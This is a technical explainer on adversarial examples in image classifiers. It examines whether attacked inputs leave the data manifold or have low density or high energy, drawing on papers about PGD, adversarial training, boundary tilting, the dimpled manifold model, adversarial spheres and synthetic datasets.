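# Adversarial examples and the data distribution: what density and energy measurements show, and what adversarial training changes

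## What manifold, density and energy mean for an attacked input

An image classifier takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "cat" or "ship". On many standard test sets, good neural networks label more than nine pictures in ten correctly. According to *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021), two research groups independently found in 2013 that a tiny change to a picture can make even the best of these networks give a wrong label. Researchers call an input an adversarial example, or an attacked input, if somebody has changed it within a small limit to make the classifier err.

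Researchers still dispute why this happens. One explanation is based on the data distribution, meaning how likely each possible picture is to occur. On this account, real pictures fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, an attack pushes a picture out of that part into a region where the network had no training examples, and training on attacked pictures fixes the problem. Proponents describe this in terms of manifolds, density or energy, and sometimes all three. These terms refer to different quantities, and an attacked input can score high on one and low on another.

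### Attacks, and training against them

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, took a picture x and a wrong label l and looked for the shortest vector r such that the network labels x + r as l while every pixel value stays between 0 and 1. Solving this exactly is hard, so they minimised a weighted sum of the length of r and the network's loss on l, the number that training reduces and that is high when the network gives l low probability. The search succeeded on every sample for every network they studied. They made AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, label a random selection of photographs "ostrich".

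The direction of the change causes the errors, not just its size. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the same group added random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read the digits, and the network still got about half of them right. Their attacked digits had less than a tenth as much distortion, and the network got none of them right.

This attack is targeted, meaning that it aims for a chosen wrong label, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. Most attempts to explain adversarial examples have dealt with untargeted attacks, according to *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019).

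Later work mostly fixes the maximum size of the change in advance, called the perturbation budget, and measures how much harm an attack can do within it. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) call the set of allowed changes S. In their experiments, each pixel channel (the red, green or blue value of one pixel) can change by at most ε. For CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they used ε = 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and 8/255 has become the customary budget. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 channel values, so tiny changes to each value can add up to a fair distance.

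The standard way to spend the budget is projected gradient descent, or PGD. It starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

x(t+1) = Π( x(t) + α · sign( ∇L(θ, x(t), y) ) )

Here θ is the network's parameters, y is the true label and L is the loss. The gradient ∇L gives the direction in which the loss rises for each channel. The sign function keeps that direction and discards the magnitude, α sets the step size, and Π clips any channel that exceeds the budget back to its limit. This is the untargeted form. A targeted attack instead takes steps that lower the loss for the chosen label.

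The point PGD reaches depends on where it starts. Mądry and colleagues restarted it up to 100,000 times around single pictures. The final losses were nearly equal, but the end points were far apart, in nearly perpendicular directions from the original picture. A picture therefore has many attacked versions, and any measurement of an attacked input is made on the version that one algorithm found.

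Adversarial training uses the same attack as a source of training data. Mądry and colleagues state its goal as a min-max problem:

min over θ of the average over (x, y) of ( max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) )

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change δ that most increases the current network's loss. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. One runs PGD on each batch against the current network, takes a training step on the results, and repeats with fresh attacks. On CIFAR-10 this gave a network that labelled 87.3% of clean test pictures correctly and 45.8% of those attacked with 20 steps of PGD. The second figure is its robust accuracy. Robust accuracy depends on the attack, so many papers now report it under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Ordinary training gives higher accuracy on clean pictures but much lower accuracy under attack.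 In *Towards Understanding the Generative Capability of Adversarially Robust Classifiers*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2021) report a standard network whose accuracy fell from 94.39% on clean pictures to 0.12% under attack at the 8/255 budget.

### Surface, support and density

The manifold hypothesis is that natural images lie on a smooth surface, the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues, 2024) bases the intuition on two observations. Images with randomly chosen pixel values look like static, however many are drawn, while any photograph can change a little, through a shift of light or a turn of the head, and remain a photograph. Estimates for common image sets put the manifold's dimension orders of magnitude below the number of pixel values. The hypothesis is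 an idealisation, and in a looser version images concentrate near the surface without lying exactly on it.

An attacked input that lies a short way off the surface does not necessarily lie outside the support or have low density. The support is the smallest closed set that has probability one, roughly everything the distribution can produce. Density is probability per unit of volume around a point.

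A toy example shows that being off the manifold, being outside the support and having low density are different properties. The data are points in a plane that all lie on a horizontal line, spread along it in a bell curve with standard deviation 1. A point 0.1 above the centre is both off the line and outside the support. Adding vertical noise with standard deviation 0.1 extends the support to the whole plane, because the noise can in principle carry a point anywhere. The point above the centre is still off the line, but its log density is only 0.5 below the centre's. A point on the line, three units from the centre, has a log density 4.5 below the centre's, which makes it about 55 times less dense than the off-line point. Similarly, a strange but genuine photograph is on the manifold and inside the support, but in a region of low density.

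Without the noise, the data lie exactly on the line and have no ordinary density. A density gives a probability when integrated over a region, but a line has no area, so any finite function that is zero off the line integrates to zero rather than one. The density would have to be zero everywhere off the line and infinite on it. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues prove that this problem affects density models however they are trained. If a sequence of ordinary density models converges to a distribution on such a thin set, the modelled density gets arbitrarily close to zero at almost every point off the set and grows without limit on the set or right beside it. To stay numerically stable, a density model has to spread some probability into the space around the set, for instance by being fitted to data with added noise.

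Without smoothing, every input off the surface has zero density, so low density does not explain the effect of an attack. Random noise also moves a picture off the surface, but in the MNIST experiment it did far less damage than the attack. With smoothing, the size of the drop in density depends on how much the modeller smoothed. In the toy case, a point at height h above the line loses h²/(2σ²) in log density, where σ is the spread of the smoothing noise. A point at height 0.1 therefore loses 0.5 when σ = 0.1 and 50 when σ = 0.01.

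A model with excellent density scores may have learned the right surface but still have the wrong distribution on it. A theorem in *Diagnosing and Fixing Manifold Overfitting in Deep Generative Models* (2022) shows that a flexible model's density can grow without bound along the whole surface while the model converges to a distribution there that differs from the data's. High likelihood on held-out pictures does not rule this out, because those pictures lie on the surface too.

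High density also does not guarantee that a point looks like a sample. In a bell curve over 3,072 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each, density is highest at the centre, but practically every sample lies about 55 units away. In *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019) explain that a point can have high density and still be nearly impossible to draw if the density around it falls off quickly. They also give the practical example of Glow, a density model trained on CIFAR-10, which almost always gave photographs of house numbers higher density than CIFAR-10 pictures.

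### Energy

Energy is another way of writing density. An energy-based model assigns each input x a number E(x) and defines

p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, where Z = ∫ exp(−E(x)) dx

Low energy means high density under that model. Z, the partition function, is the constant that makes the densities integrate to one. Computing it means adding up exp(−E(x)) over every possible input, which is infeasible for images. Even if each color channel of each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^3,072 possible CIFAR-10 images, a number with 925 digits. For most choices of energy, nobody can even estimate Z reliably.

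Much of the time nobody needs to. As Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, note, the energy fixes the density up to a constant factor, and the factor cancels when one compares two inputs under the same model:

log p(x) − log p(x′) = E(x′) − E(x)

If x is a clean picture and x′ its attacked version, the right-hand side is the energy gap. A gap of 5 means that the model gives the attacked picture about 1/148 of the density it gives the clean one. Some papers subtract in the opposite order, so the sign needs checking. Z doesn't cancel when we compare two models, because each has its own. If a picture has energy −12 under one network and −7 under another, we can't tell from those energies alone which network gives it the higher density.

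Energy cannot show whether an attacked input lies outside the support of the data distribution either. Since exp(−E(x)) is positive for any finite energy, an energy-based model gives every image some density, so no attack can move an input outside the model's own support.

### Reading energy from a classifier

An ordinary classifier looks like the wrong place to find a density over pictures, since nobody trains it to have one. For each label k it computes a score, the logit f(x, k), and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

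p(y | x) = exp(f(x, y)) / Σₖ exp(f(x, k))

Grathwohl and colleagues observed that one can read the same scores as energies. Take the joint energy of a picture and a label to be

E(x, y) = −f(x, y)

so that p(x, y) = exp(f(x, y)) / Z. Summing over the labels gives p(x), and with it the marginal energy of the picture alone:

E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(f(x, k))

Dividing p(x, y) by p(x) cancels Z and returns the softmax formula, so the new interpretation agrees with the classifier's usual behaviour. It also uses the overall level of the logits, which the usual interpretation ignores. Adding the same number c to all the logits of one picture leaves the class probabilities unchanged but lowers both energies by c. Choosing a different c for each picture can therefore give the pictures almost any marginal energies without changing any predictions.

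Ordinary training therefore places no direct constraint on the marginal energy. Its values depend on the architecture and the course of training, and may or may not track how common a picture is. Grathwohl and colleagues train a classifier called a joint energy-based model, or JEM, to make its energy track this. Alongside the usual loss, they lower the energy of real pictures and raise the energy of pictures drawn from the model itself. They approximate these draws by following the energy downhill from a starting point, adding noise at each step. On CIFAR-10 their JEM labelled 92.9% of test pictures correctly, against 95.8% for a standard network of similar design. Reading E(x) as a density has some justification for a JEM but is mostly an assumption for a standard classifier.

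The two energies meet in the loss. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy, the negative log probability of the true label. Putting the softmax formula into it gives

L(x, y) = −log p(y | x) = −f(x, y) + log Σₖ exp(f(x, k)) = E(x, y) − E(x)

Zhu and colleagues use this identity to express both attack and defence in terms of energy. A PGD attack increases the difference between the joint and the marginal energy, and adversarial training reduces it.

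An attack therefore guarantees a wider difference between the two energies, but not a rise in either one. For example, an invented classifier with three labels might give a clean picture logits of 5, 1 and 0, where the first label is the true one. The joint energy is −5 and the marginal energy is about −5.02, so the loss is close to zero. If an attack changes the logits to 2, 6 and 0, the network prefers the second label and the loss rises to about 4. The joint energy rises by 3, to −2, while the marginal energy falls by about 1, to −6.02. Someone who plots the joint energy will report that the attack moved the picture to lower density, while someone who plots the marginal energy will report that it moved to higher density.

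The joint energy gap also depends on the scale of the logits. Doubling every logit doubles the gap without changing any predicted label, so one network may have a larger gap than another partly because its logits are larger.

### The claim under test

The idea that attacked inputs are improbable dates from their discovery, when Szegedy and colleagues described them as low-probability "pockets" in the manifold that are hard to find by random sampling around a picture. They meant the manifold "represented by the network", which need not be the surface of natural pictures. They compared the set of attacked inputs to the rational numbers because it has extremely low probability but comes close to virtually every test picture.

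That comparison concerns the probability of a set, not the density at a point. A number drawn from a bell curve has zero chance of being rational, yet the curve is no lower at the rationals than at their neighbours. Attacked inputs could be rare in the same way, as thinly scattered points that each have ordinary density. Another objection to this picture, raised in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), is that it offers no mechanism by which training would create such pockets. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2018), reports later work that found attacked inputs in large, high-dimensional regions. It lists the view that they lie off the data manifold as a separate hypothesis.

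*Your Classifier Can Do More* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds on that off-manifold view. It claims that attacks almost surely move a picture off the data manifold, and that attacked pictures typically lie "near the boundaries or even outside the support" of the data, where density is low and energy is high. It also claims that after adversarial training, attacked pictures return to low energy and high density, close to the clean ones. As evidence, it reports that the joint energies classifiers give to clean and attacked CIFAR-10 pictures are much closer together after adversarial training than before it.

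The argument is that an attacked picture off the manifold lies outside the support of the data distribution, so it has low density and therefore high energy. The last step holds only if the classifier's energy follows the density of real pictures, and standard training doesn't ensure that. The claim about adversarial training is also ambiguous. Adversarial training changes the parameters θ but not the pictures, the attack budget or the data distribution. If an attacked picture has low energy after adversarial training, it may be the same picture as before, evaluated with a new energy function, or it may be a different picture, produced by attacking the new network, that looks more like the data.

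Testing the claim therefore means answering three questions that it combines. The first is whether attacks move inputs off the manifold of real images, along it, or both, and whether this differs between standard and robust networks. The second is by which measure attacked inputs count as improbable: distance from the manifold, density under a separately trained model, or energy computed from the classifier under attack. The third is whether adversarial training changes where attacked inputs end up or only the energy that the network assigns to them.

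## Geometric arguments and datasets whose manifold is known

Counting dimensions helps answer whether attacks move pictures off the data manifold. Suppose natural pictures lie on a smooth surface of k dimensions in a space of n pixel values. Close to any one picture the surface is nearly flat, with k directions running along it and n − k leading away from it. The number n − k is called the codimension, a standard term also used in *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019). A step in a random direction stays on the surface only if its component in each of those n − k directions is exactly zero, which has probability zero. Almost any change to a picture, however small, therefore takes it off the surface.

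The count also gives the proportions. Give the step n independent random components of equal typical size, and rotate the axes so that the first k run along the surface. On average each axis carries 1/n of the squared length, so

share of the step's length along the surface ≈ √(k/n)

For CIFAR-10, n is 3,072. Suppose the surface had 30 dimensions. The share would then be √(30/3,072), or about 10%, and the step would make an angle of about 84 degrees with the surface. Published estimates of the dimension are somewhat lower. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated that the natural pictures in each CIFAR-10 class have about 10 dimensions, based on how their variance spreads over directions, or about 20, based on the distances between near neighbours. These estimates give shares of about 6% and 8%. The neighbour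 method underestimates the dimension when there are few pictures, so the true dimension may be higher, but even 128 dimensions would raise the share only to about 20%.

With pixel values from 0 to 1 and the customary limit of 8/255, random noise that moves every channel up or down by the full amount has a length of 1.74. If the manifold has 30 dimensions, the noise has a component of about 0.17 along the manifold and 1.73 perpendicular to it. A PGD attack that changes every channel by the full amount has the same length. The noise also leaves the manifold, but it does far less damage than an attack, as in the MNIST experiment of Szegedy and colleagues. Being off the manifold therefore can't be enough to make an input adversarial. Similarly, the fact that attacks are nearly perpendicular to the manifold means little unless they are closer to perpendicular than a random step.

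### Boundaries that run close to the data

The position of the classifier's decision boundary, the set of inputs where its label changes, distinguishes an attack from noise. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that this boundary extends beyond the surface of real data and can lie very close to that surface while still separating the classes on it correctly.

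Suppose each picture has two coordinates, u and v. Let u be +1 for every real picture in one class and −1 for every real picture in the other, and let v be zero for all real pictures. A classifier that uses the sign of u + t·v labels every real picture correctly, whatever t is. But the distance from a real picture to the boundary is 1/√(1 + t²), which is 1 when t = 0 and about 0.01 when t = 100. As t grows, the boundary becomes nearly parallel to the data surface, v = 0, so the shortest attack runs almost straight along v, off the surface.

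Random noise rarely moves an input along that route. In 3,072 dimensions, a random step typically has only 1/√3,072 of its length along any one direction, so it has to be about 55 times as long as the shortest attack to move the input as far towards a flat boundary.

Real data usually vary a little in every direction, so tilting the boundary changes some labels, though often very few. Tanay and Griffin work out a case with normally distributed data whose variance is 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 10% to 90% of a right angle changes the labels of only 0.2% of the data but brings the boundary about six times closer to the centre of a class.

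That shows what a classifier could do, but not why training would lead it to do so, which they attribute to overfitting. They trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at seven levels of regularisation, the penalty that keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. Under the strongest penalty, the classifier's weights pointed within about 4 degrees of the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. Under the weakest, they pointed about 83 degrees away from it, into directions where the digits hardly vary, and much smaller changes fooled the classifier. The error on test digits was lowest at an intermediate penalty. The weights never moved into directions with no variance at all, because a classifier can't overfit along a direction in which the training pictures are all alike.

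A large codimension does not by itself produce adversarial examples close to the original images. In a toy problem from the same paper, each picture has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. Within a class, 5,000 pixels never vary, so the codimension is 5,000. A linear classifier trained on these pictures weighted the right half evenly, and could be fooled only by turning that half visibly grey. Tanay and Griffin then replaced 5% of the pictures with pure noise and trained again. Without regularisation, the weight vector rotated by 87 degrees, and a barely perceptible change was enough to fool the classifier. With regularisation, it rotated by only 3 degrees.

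### The number of directions off the surface

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, give codimension a larger role. Training constrains the classifier only at the data points, and when the codimension is high, there are many directions away from the surface in which an attack might succeed. They trained classifiers on points from circles placed in spaces of increasing dimension, attacked them with a one-step gradient attack, and measured the angle between each attack and the directions perpendicular to the data. Because a circle is one-dimensional, it is easy to calculate how often a random direction would be at least as close to perpendicular.

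| Codimension | 1 | 10 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks within 10 degrees of perpendicular | 88% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Random directions within 10 degrees | 11% | 41% | 92% | over 99.9% |

At codimension 1 and 10, attacks clearly point off the surface more than random directions do. At 100 they hardly differ from random directions, and at 500 they point slightly more along the surface. Images are at the high end of this range or beyond it, so the angle is poor evidence for them. The argument about the number of directions still holds, because each additional direction off the surface is another in which the training data doesn't keep the boundary away.

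Salvatore and colleagues develop a version of this for modern networks. For each class they consider the set of all inputs to which the network gives that class a probability above 90%. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the probability passes the threshold. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, these samples vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, against about 10 for real pictures of the class by the same measure. The proposal is that a set this large comes close to every picture, so that every picture has an attack nearby. They support it with a formula for a simplified case, the distance from a random point x to an ellipsoid of d dimensions in a space of D:

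average squared distance ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the typical radius of the ellipsoid. With D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

This captures a trend but not the scale of attacks. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, and the usual budget allows at most 1.74. "Dimension" may also be the wrong word for what they measured. If a continuous network gives an input a probability above 90%, it does the same for every input close enough to it, so the set of such inputs has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not. The 3,060 figure measures how widely the samples spread. Since the samples start as random noise, which spreads in every direction, a network that needs only a small change to the noise will score high almost automatically.

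The same caution applies to their main test. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional class regions, and reaching those regions from noise took a larger change. Some of that correlation may come from the sampling method. The dimension also did not have to fall much for robustness to rise. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% still had class regions with dimensions from about 1,400 to 3,000, depending on the class. The most robust networks averaged about 250, still far above the dimension of real pictures.

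### The dimpled manifold model

In *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, Adi Shamir, Odelia Melamed and Oriel BenShmuel give a different reason why the boundary ends up so close to the data. They think that during training the boundary first moves quickly up against the whole surface of natural images, then slowly bends around the training pictures, forming shallow dimples that put each one on its correct side. Steep changes in the network's output perpendicular to the surface make this bending easier, because shallow dimples are then enough, but they also let an attack cross the boundary with a small step off the surface.

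This process is directly visible in two and three dimensions. When the paper trained small networks on points along a line or in a plane, the boundary moved up to the data within a few passes through the training set and then bent. The evidence for CIFAR-10 is indirect. The average distance from test pictures to the boundary fell during the first few passes and then fluctuated, but it was already small before training began, so the first phase explains less of the boundary's closeness to the data.

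The model also offers an explanation for an experiment that Ilyas and colleagues ran in 2019. In a two-class version, one attacks every cat picture until a network classifies it as guacamole, attacks every guacamole picture until the network classifies it as a cat, and trains a new network on the altered pictures with those wrong labels. The new network still classifies many ordinary cat pictures correctly. According to the dimpled model, the attacks push cat pictures down through the first network's boundary and guacamole pictures up through it. The new network's boundary has to separate the displaced pictures, so it ends up nearly the same as the old one. Ilyas and colleagues attributed the result to real but imperceptible patterns that predict the label, and Shamir and colleagues accept that both descriptions may be right.

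For real images, they approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture to k numbers and reconstructs it. They then measured how much of each attack ran along the surface, how much of the change in the logits came from that part, and how much further an attack had to go if it could move only along the surface. The table compares those measurements with the values expected from dimension counting if the network's gradient has no preferred orientation. Such a gradient should have a fraction s = √(k/n) of its length along the surface, so the part of a small attack that runs along the surface should produce s² of the change in the logits, and an attack restricted to the surface should have to go 1/s times as far.

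| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel values n, surface dimensions k | 784, 16 | 3,072, 128 | 150,528, 3,584 |
| Attack's length along the surface: measured | 27% | 18% | 18% |
| Predicted by counting | 14% | 20% | 15% |
| Effect of that part on the logits: measured | 8% | 4% | 2% |
| Predicted by counting | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| Extra distance for attacks along the surface: measured | 3.6 times | 6.2 times | 5.7 times |
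| Predicted by counting | 7.0 times | 4.9 times | 6.5 times |

On all three datasets, MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet (a large collection of photographs), attacks that could move only off the surface were just 1% to 3% longer than unrestricted ones. Counting dimensions alone predicts a similar increase of 1% to 2%. The paper points out that most directions are nearly perpendicular to a thin surface. CIFAR-10 is the only dataset where attacks avoid the surface more than a random step would, and the difference is small. On MNIST, attacks run along the surface about twice as much as a random step. The paper's measurements fit the dimpled model, but most networks with short attacks would give measurements that fit it equally well.

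The approximate surface is also crude. The autoencoder was trained on only two classes of CIFAR-10, planes and cars, and its reconstructions lay 7.88 from the originals on average, about 26 times the length of a typical attack. It still found meaningful directions. Attacks restricted to the surface made visible, sensible changes, such as colouring a plane and shortening its wings to make a bird, whereas attacks off the surface looked like faint noise around the object. The dimple model predicts that adversarial training deepens the dimples, so attacks on robust networks should run more along the surface.

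### Two spheres: errors on the manifold itself

With natural images, nobody can say for certain whether an attacked image is on the manifold. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) avoids this problem by using a synthetic dataset, which later papers call "adversarial spheres". Its points are drawn uniformly from two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, one for each class, with radii 1 and 1.3. The manifold, the density and the correct labels are therefore all known exactly.

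"Adversarial Spheres" trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and the network made no errors on 10 million fresh points from each sphere. The paper then attacked it with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original radius after every step, so the result is still a valid data point of the same class. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

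These attacked inputs are still on the manifold, and they don't have low density, since the density is the same everywhere on a sphere. So neither distance from the manifold nor low density explains the adversarial examples for this dataset.

How can errors be so rare and yet so close to everything? In high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's area lies near its equator, whichever direction one calls up. A single coordinate of a random point on a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions typically differs from zero by only about 0.045. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the sphere wrong and we gather all the errors into one cap around a pole, which is the arrangement that keeps them furthest from other points. The cap has to reach down to a height of about 0.10, so a typical point near the equator is only about 0.10 away from it. Gilmer and colleagues prove the general version: no matter what the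 model is, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n

where μ is the error rate and Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations that a bell curve exceeds with probability μ. Cutting the error rate from 1% to one in ten million raises this limit only from about 0.10 to 0.23. In 60 training runs with three kinds of network, the measured distances stayed close to the limit. On this dataset the only way to gain much robustness is to have far fewer ordinary errors.

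One of the networks was simple enough to show where the errors come from. Its decision boundary is an ellipsoid, with one coefficient for each of 500 axes, and it makes no errors only if every coefficient lies between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, 325 of the coefficients were outside this range, yet the network's estimated error rate was about 10⁻²⁰. On a random point, the mistakes along different axes average out, but an attack can push the point towards an axis whose coefficient is wrong. When the same network was trained on unlimited fresh data, every coefficient was within the range and it had no adversarial examples.

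However, experiments on the spheres cannot test the other accounts. Each sphere has 499 dimensions in a 500-dimensional space, so only one direction leads off the surface, and a random step has 99.9% of its length along the surface. Photographs are close to the opposite extreme, where most directions lead off the surface.

The distance to the nearest error also depends much less on test error for images. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average distance of 6.59 from them, so no general theorem can show that errors this frequent must be close. A standard network had an error rate of 0.7% and an average distance to the nearest error of 1.3. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues was more robust, with an estimated average distance of 5.0, even though its error rate was twice as high, at 1.4%.

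### Curves whose true label a program can compute

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, built a dataset closer to images. Each picture shows a curve on a 60 × 60 grid, and the task is to decide whether the curve crosses itself. A program turns a list of hidden numbers into 100 points along the curve, draws the picture from those points, and computes the correct label. The 100 points have 200 coordinates, so the pictures lie on a surface of at most 200 dimensions in the 3,600-dimensional pixel space. The classes also touch, because a curve can come arbitrarily close to crossing itself. An error on such a curve is more excusable than one on a big open loop, and the study measures how excusable each error is by how little the hidden numbers must change to change the true label.

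They trained a standard image network on 66 million pictures without repeating any, and it labelled 98.75% of test pictures correctly. An attack that changed the pixels by a total length of 0.15, which is very hard to see, cut accuracy to 12.86%. Attacks that changed the hidden numbers instead, which keeps the picture on the manifold, left accuracy at 94.8% even at the most effective of nine attack sizes. The pixel attacks caused errors on curves of every difficulty, including obvious ones, while the errors on the manifold tended to involve curves that people also find ambiguous.

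The 94.8% may somewhat overstate the network's robustness. The attack on the hidden numbers pushes the picture away from its original label, and a large push often changes the true label too. If the network then predicts the new label correctly, the attack has failed. An attack that searched only among curves with an unchanged label might find more errors. Still, the gap between 12.86% and 94.8% is large, and the location of the manifold is known in this case.

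This result is also hard to reconcile with Tanay and Griffin's suggestion that attacks on deep networks come from overfitting. Attacks that changed pixels succeeded almost everywhere, even though the network never saw the same picture twice and so had little opportunity to overfit.

To test whether leaving the manifold caused the errors, Kindermans and Staats trained another network on pictures with random noise added to each pixel (standard deviation 0.08). The noise thickens the manifold enough to include the attacked pictures. Accuracy under the same pixel attack rose from 12.86% to 92.84%, and most of the remaining errors were on difficult curves.

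The noise experiment also shows that a network can be vulnerable at points that are not improbable under its noisy training distribution. PGD still did much more damage to the noise-trained networks than random noise of the same length, although, as the paper notes, the two changes are equally likely under the training noise. Counting only the noise around one clean picture, an attack of length 0.15 lowers the log density by about 1.8, whereas a typical noisy training picture, at a distance of about 4.8, has a log density about 1,800 lower than the clean one. The network classifies nearly all of those noisy pictures correctly, and its remaining errors are at points of far higher density.

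### From constructed data to photographs

Constructed data are useful for refuting general claims. The spheres show that an attack doesn't have to leave the manifold, and Tanay and Griffin's half-black, half-white pictures show that high codimension doesn't guarantee close attacks. But we can't use either to estimate how often attacks on photographs succeed by leaving the manifold. The two datasets with known surfaces give opposite results, at least partly because one has a single direction off the surface and the other has at least 3,400.

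Raising the image resolution is a more direct test, because it adds pixel dimensions without adding any to the manifold. When Kindermans and Staats doubled the resolution to 120 × 120, test accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the strongest attack restricted to the manifold lowered it only to 98.62%. Attacks on the pixels became more effective. Training with noise helped again, but for an equal change per pixel, it gave an accuracy of 88.52%, compared with 92.84% at the lower resolution. Tanay and Griffin, however, enlarged handwritten digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 and found that fooling a linear classifier took the same visible change as before. Extra dimensions seem to make deep networks more vulnerable, but they need not do so for a well-regularised linear classifier. This fits the view that codimension makes adversarial examples possible, while training determines whether the decision boundary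 lies close to the data.

Photographs pose difficulties that the curves don't. One ImageNet picture shows both a dog and a pile of cherries, so it has no single correct label. There are about 55 times as many curves (66 million) as images in the ImageNet training set, and a network trained on 2 million curves, still more than ImageNet has, was noticeably less accurate. Noise training removed 92% of the successful pixel attacks on the curves but has been a much weaker defence on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Kindermans and Staats expect that a larger and cleaner ImageNet would make noise training somewhat more effective, but that ordinary networks trained on such a dataset would still have adversarial examples.

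## Distance from the manifold measured on real images

The manifold of natural images has no known formula, so measuring how far an attack moves an image off it requires an approximation of the manifold. Researchers have mostly used generative models, nearest neighbours or principal components, and "off the manifold" means something slightly different in each case.

An autoencoder gives a curved surface. Its encoder compresses a picture to a code z, its decoder rebuilds a picture from the code, and the learned manifold is the set of all pictures the decoder can produce. The standard model of this kind is the variational autoencoder, or VAE, which tends to produce blurred pictures. A VAE-GAN adds another network that learns to tell the decoder's pictures from real ones, and the decoder trains to fool it, which sharpens the output. To project an attacked picture x̃ onto the learned manifold,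 one searches for the code whose picture comes closest:

π(x̃) = dec(z*), where z* minimises ‖dec(z) − x̃‖

The distance from the manifold is then ‖x̃ − π(x̃)‖.

The nearest-neighbour method doesn't require a generative model. It takes the training pictures closest to the picture in question (50 of them, for example), treats the directions towards them as the directions along the manifold, and uses least squares to find the closest point in that flat subspace. Principal component analysis is cruder because it uses the same directions for every picture in a class, however the true surface curves. It finds the directions in which the training pictures of that class vary most and keeps the first few hundred as the manifold.

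### Attacks on letters, digits and clothes

Stutz, Hein and Schiele made the best-known measurement in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018). They used three sets of real images: EMNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (small grayscale images of clothes) and CelebA (faces, which the networks had to label as male or female). They also built FONTS, a set in which a program randomly shifts, shears, scales and rotates the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. Because they wrote the program, they knew the manifold of FONTS exactly.

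They attacked 1,000 test pictures per network with PGD. Each pixel could change by up to 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, about ten times the usual 8/255, but the attack stopped as soon as the label changed. For FONTS, they projected each attacked letter by searching over shifts, shears, scalings and rotations while keeping the typeface and letter fixed. For EMNIST, they projected onto a subspace defined by the 50 nearest neighbours and passing through the original test picture.

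On FONTS, the projection of an attacked letter onto the manifold was almost always the original test image. Its distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the size of the attack, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. EMNIST gave the same result with the cruder approximation. Stutz and colleagues conclude that ordinary attacked inputs are essentially off the manifold, and even that they have zero probability, because an attack changes many background pixels that never vary in EMNIST.

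### Random noise leaves at nearly the same angle

The paper compares the distances of attacked images from the manifold with those of clean test images and of attacks confined to the manifold. It uses random noise of equal size only as a baseline in the training experiments, not in this distance comparison.

The missing figures follow from the dimension count in the previous section. With the typeface and letter fixed, the FONTS manifold has six dimensions (two for shift, two for shear, one each for scale and rotation) in a space of 784 pixels. A random step would have about 9% of its length along the manifold and would end at a distance from it equal to 99.6% of the step's length. The EMNIST subspace has at most 50 dimensions, so the corresponding figures are about 25% and 97%. On both datasets, noise would therefore look like an almost perpendicular attack by this measure. Noise also changes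 the background pixels, so a noisy image has zero probability in the same sense.

Distance from the manifold is an insensitive measure. By Pythagoras, an attack whose component along the manifold is half its total length would still end up 87% of that length away from the manifold. The component along the manifold is more informative, and *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* compared it with noise.

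Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect attacks to be perpendicular to the manifold. If a well-trained network has the same low loss everywhere on the manifold near a picture, the gradient of the loss must point straight off the manifold. Attacks would then be more perpendicular than noise, but in the dimpled manifold measurements on MNIST they were less so. The premise can't hold exactly either, because Stutz and colleagues also found attacks that stay on the manifold and raise the loss there.

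Some of the resemblance to noise comes from the per-pixel limit. The dimpled manifold paper explains that an attack with this limit scales tiny and large gradient entries to the same size, which turns the step away from the true gradient and spreads it over the background. An attack limited by total length concentrates on the object instead. Stutz and colleagues repeated their measurement with a length-based attack, and those inputs also left the manifold.

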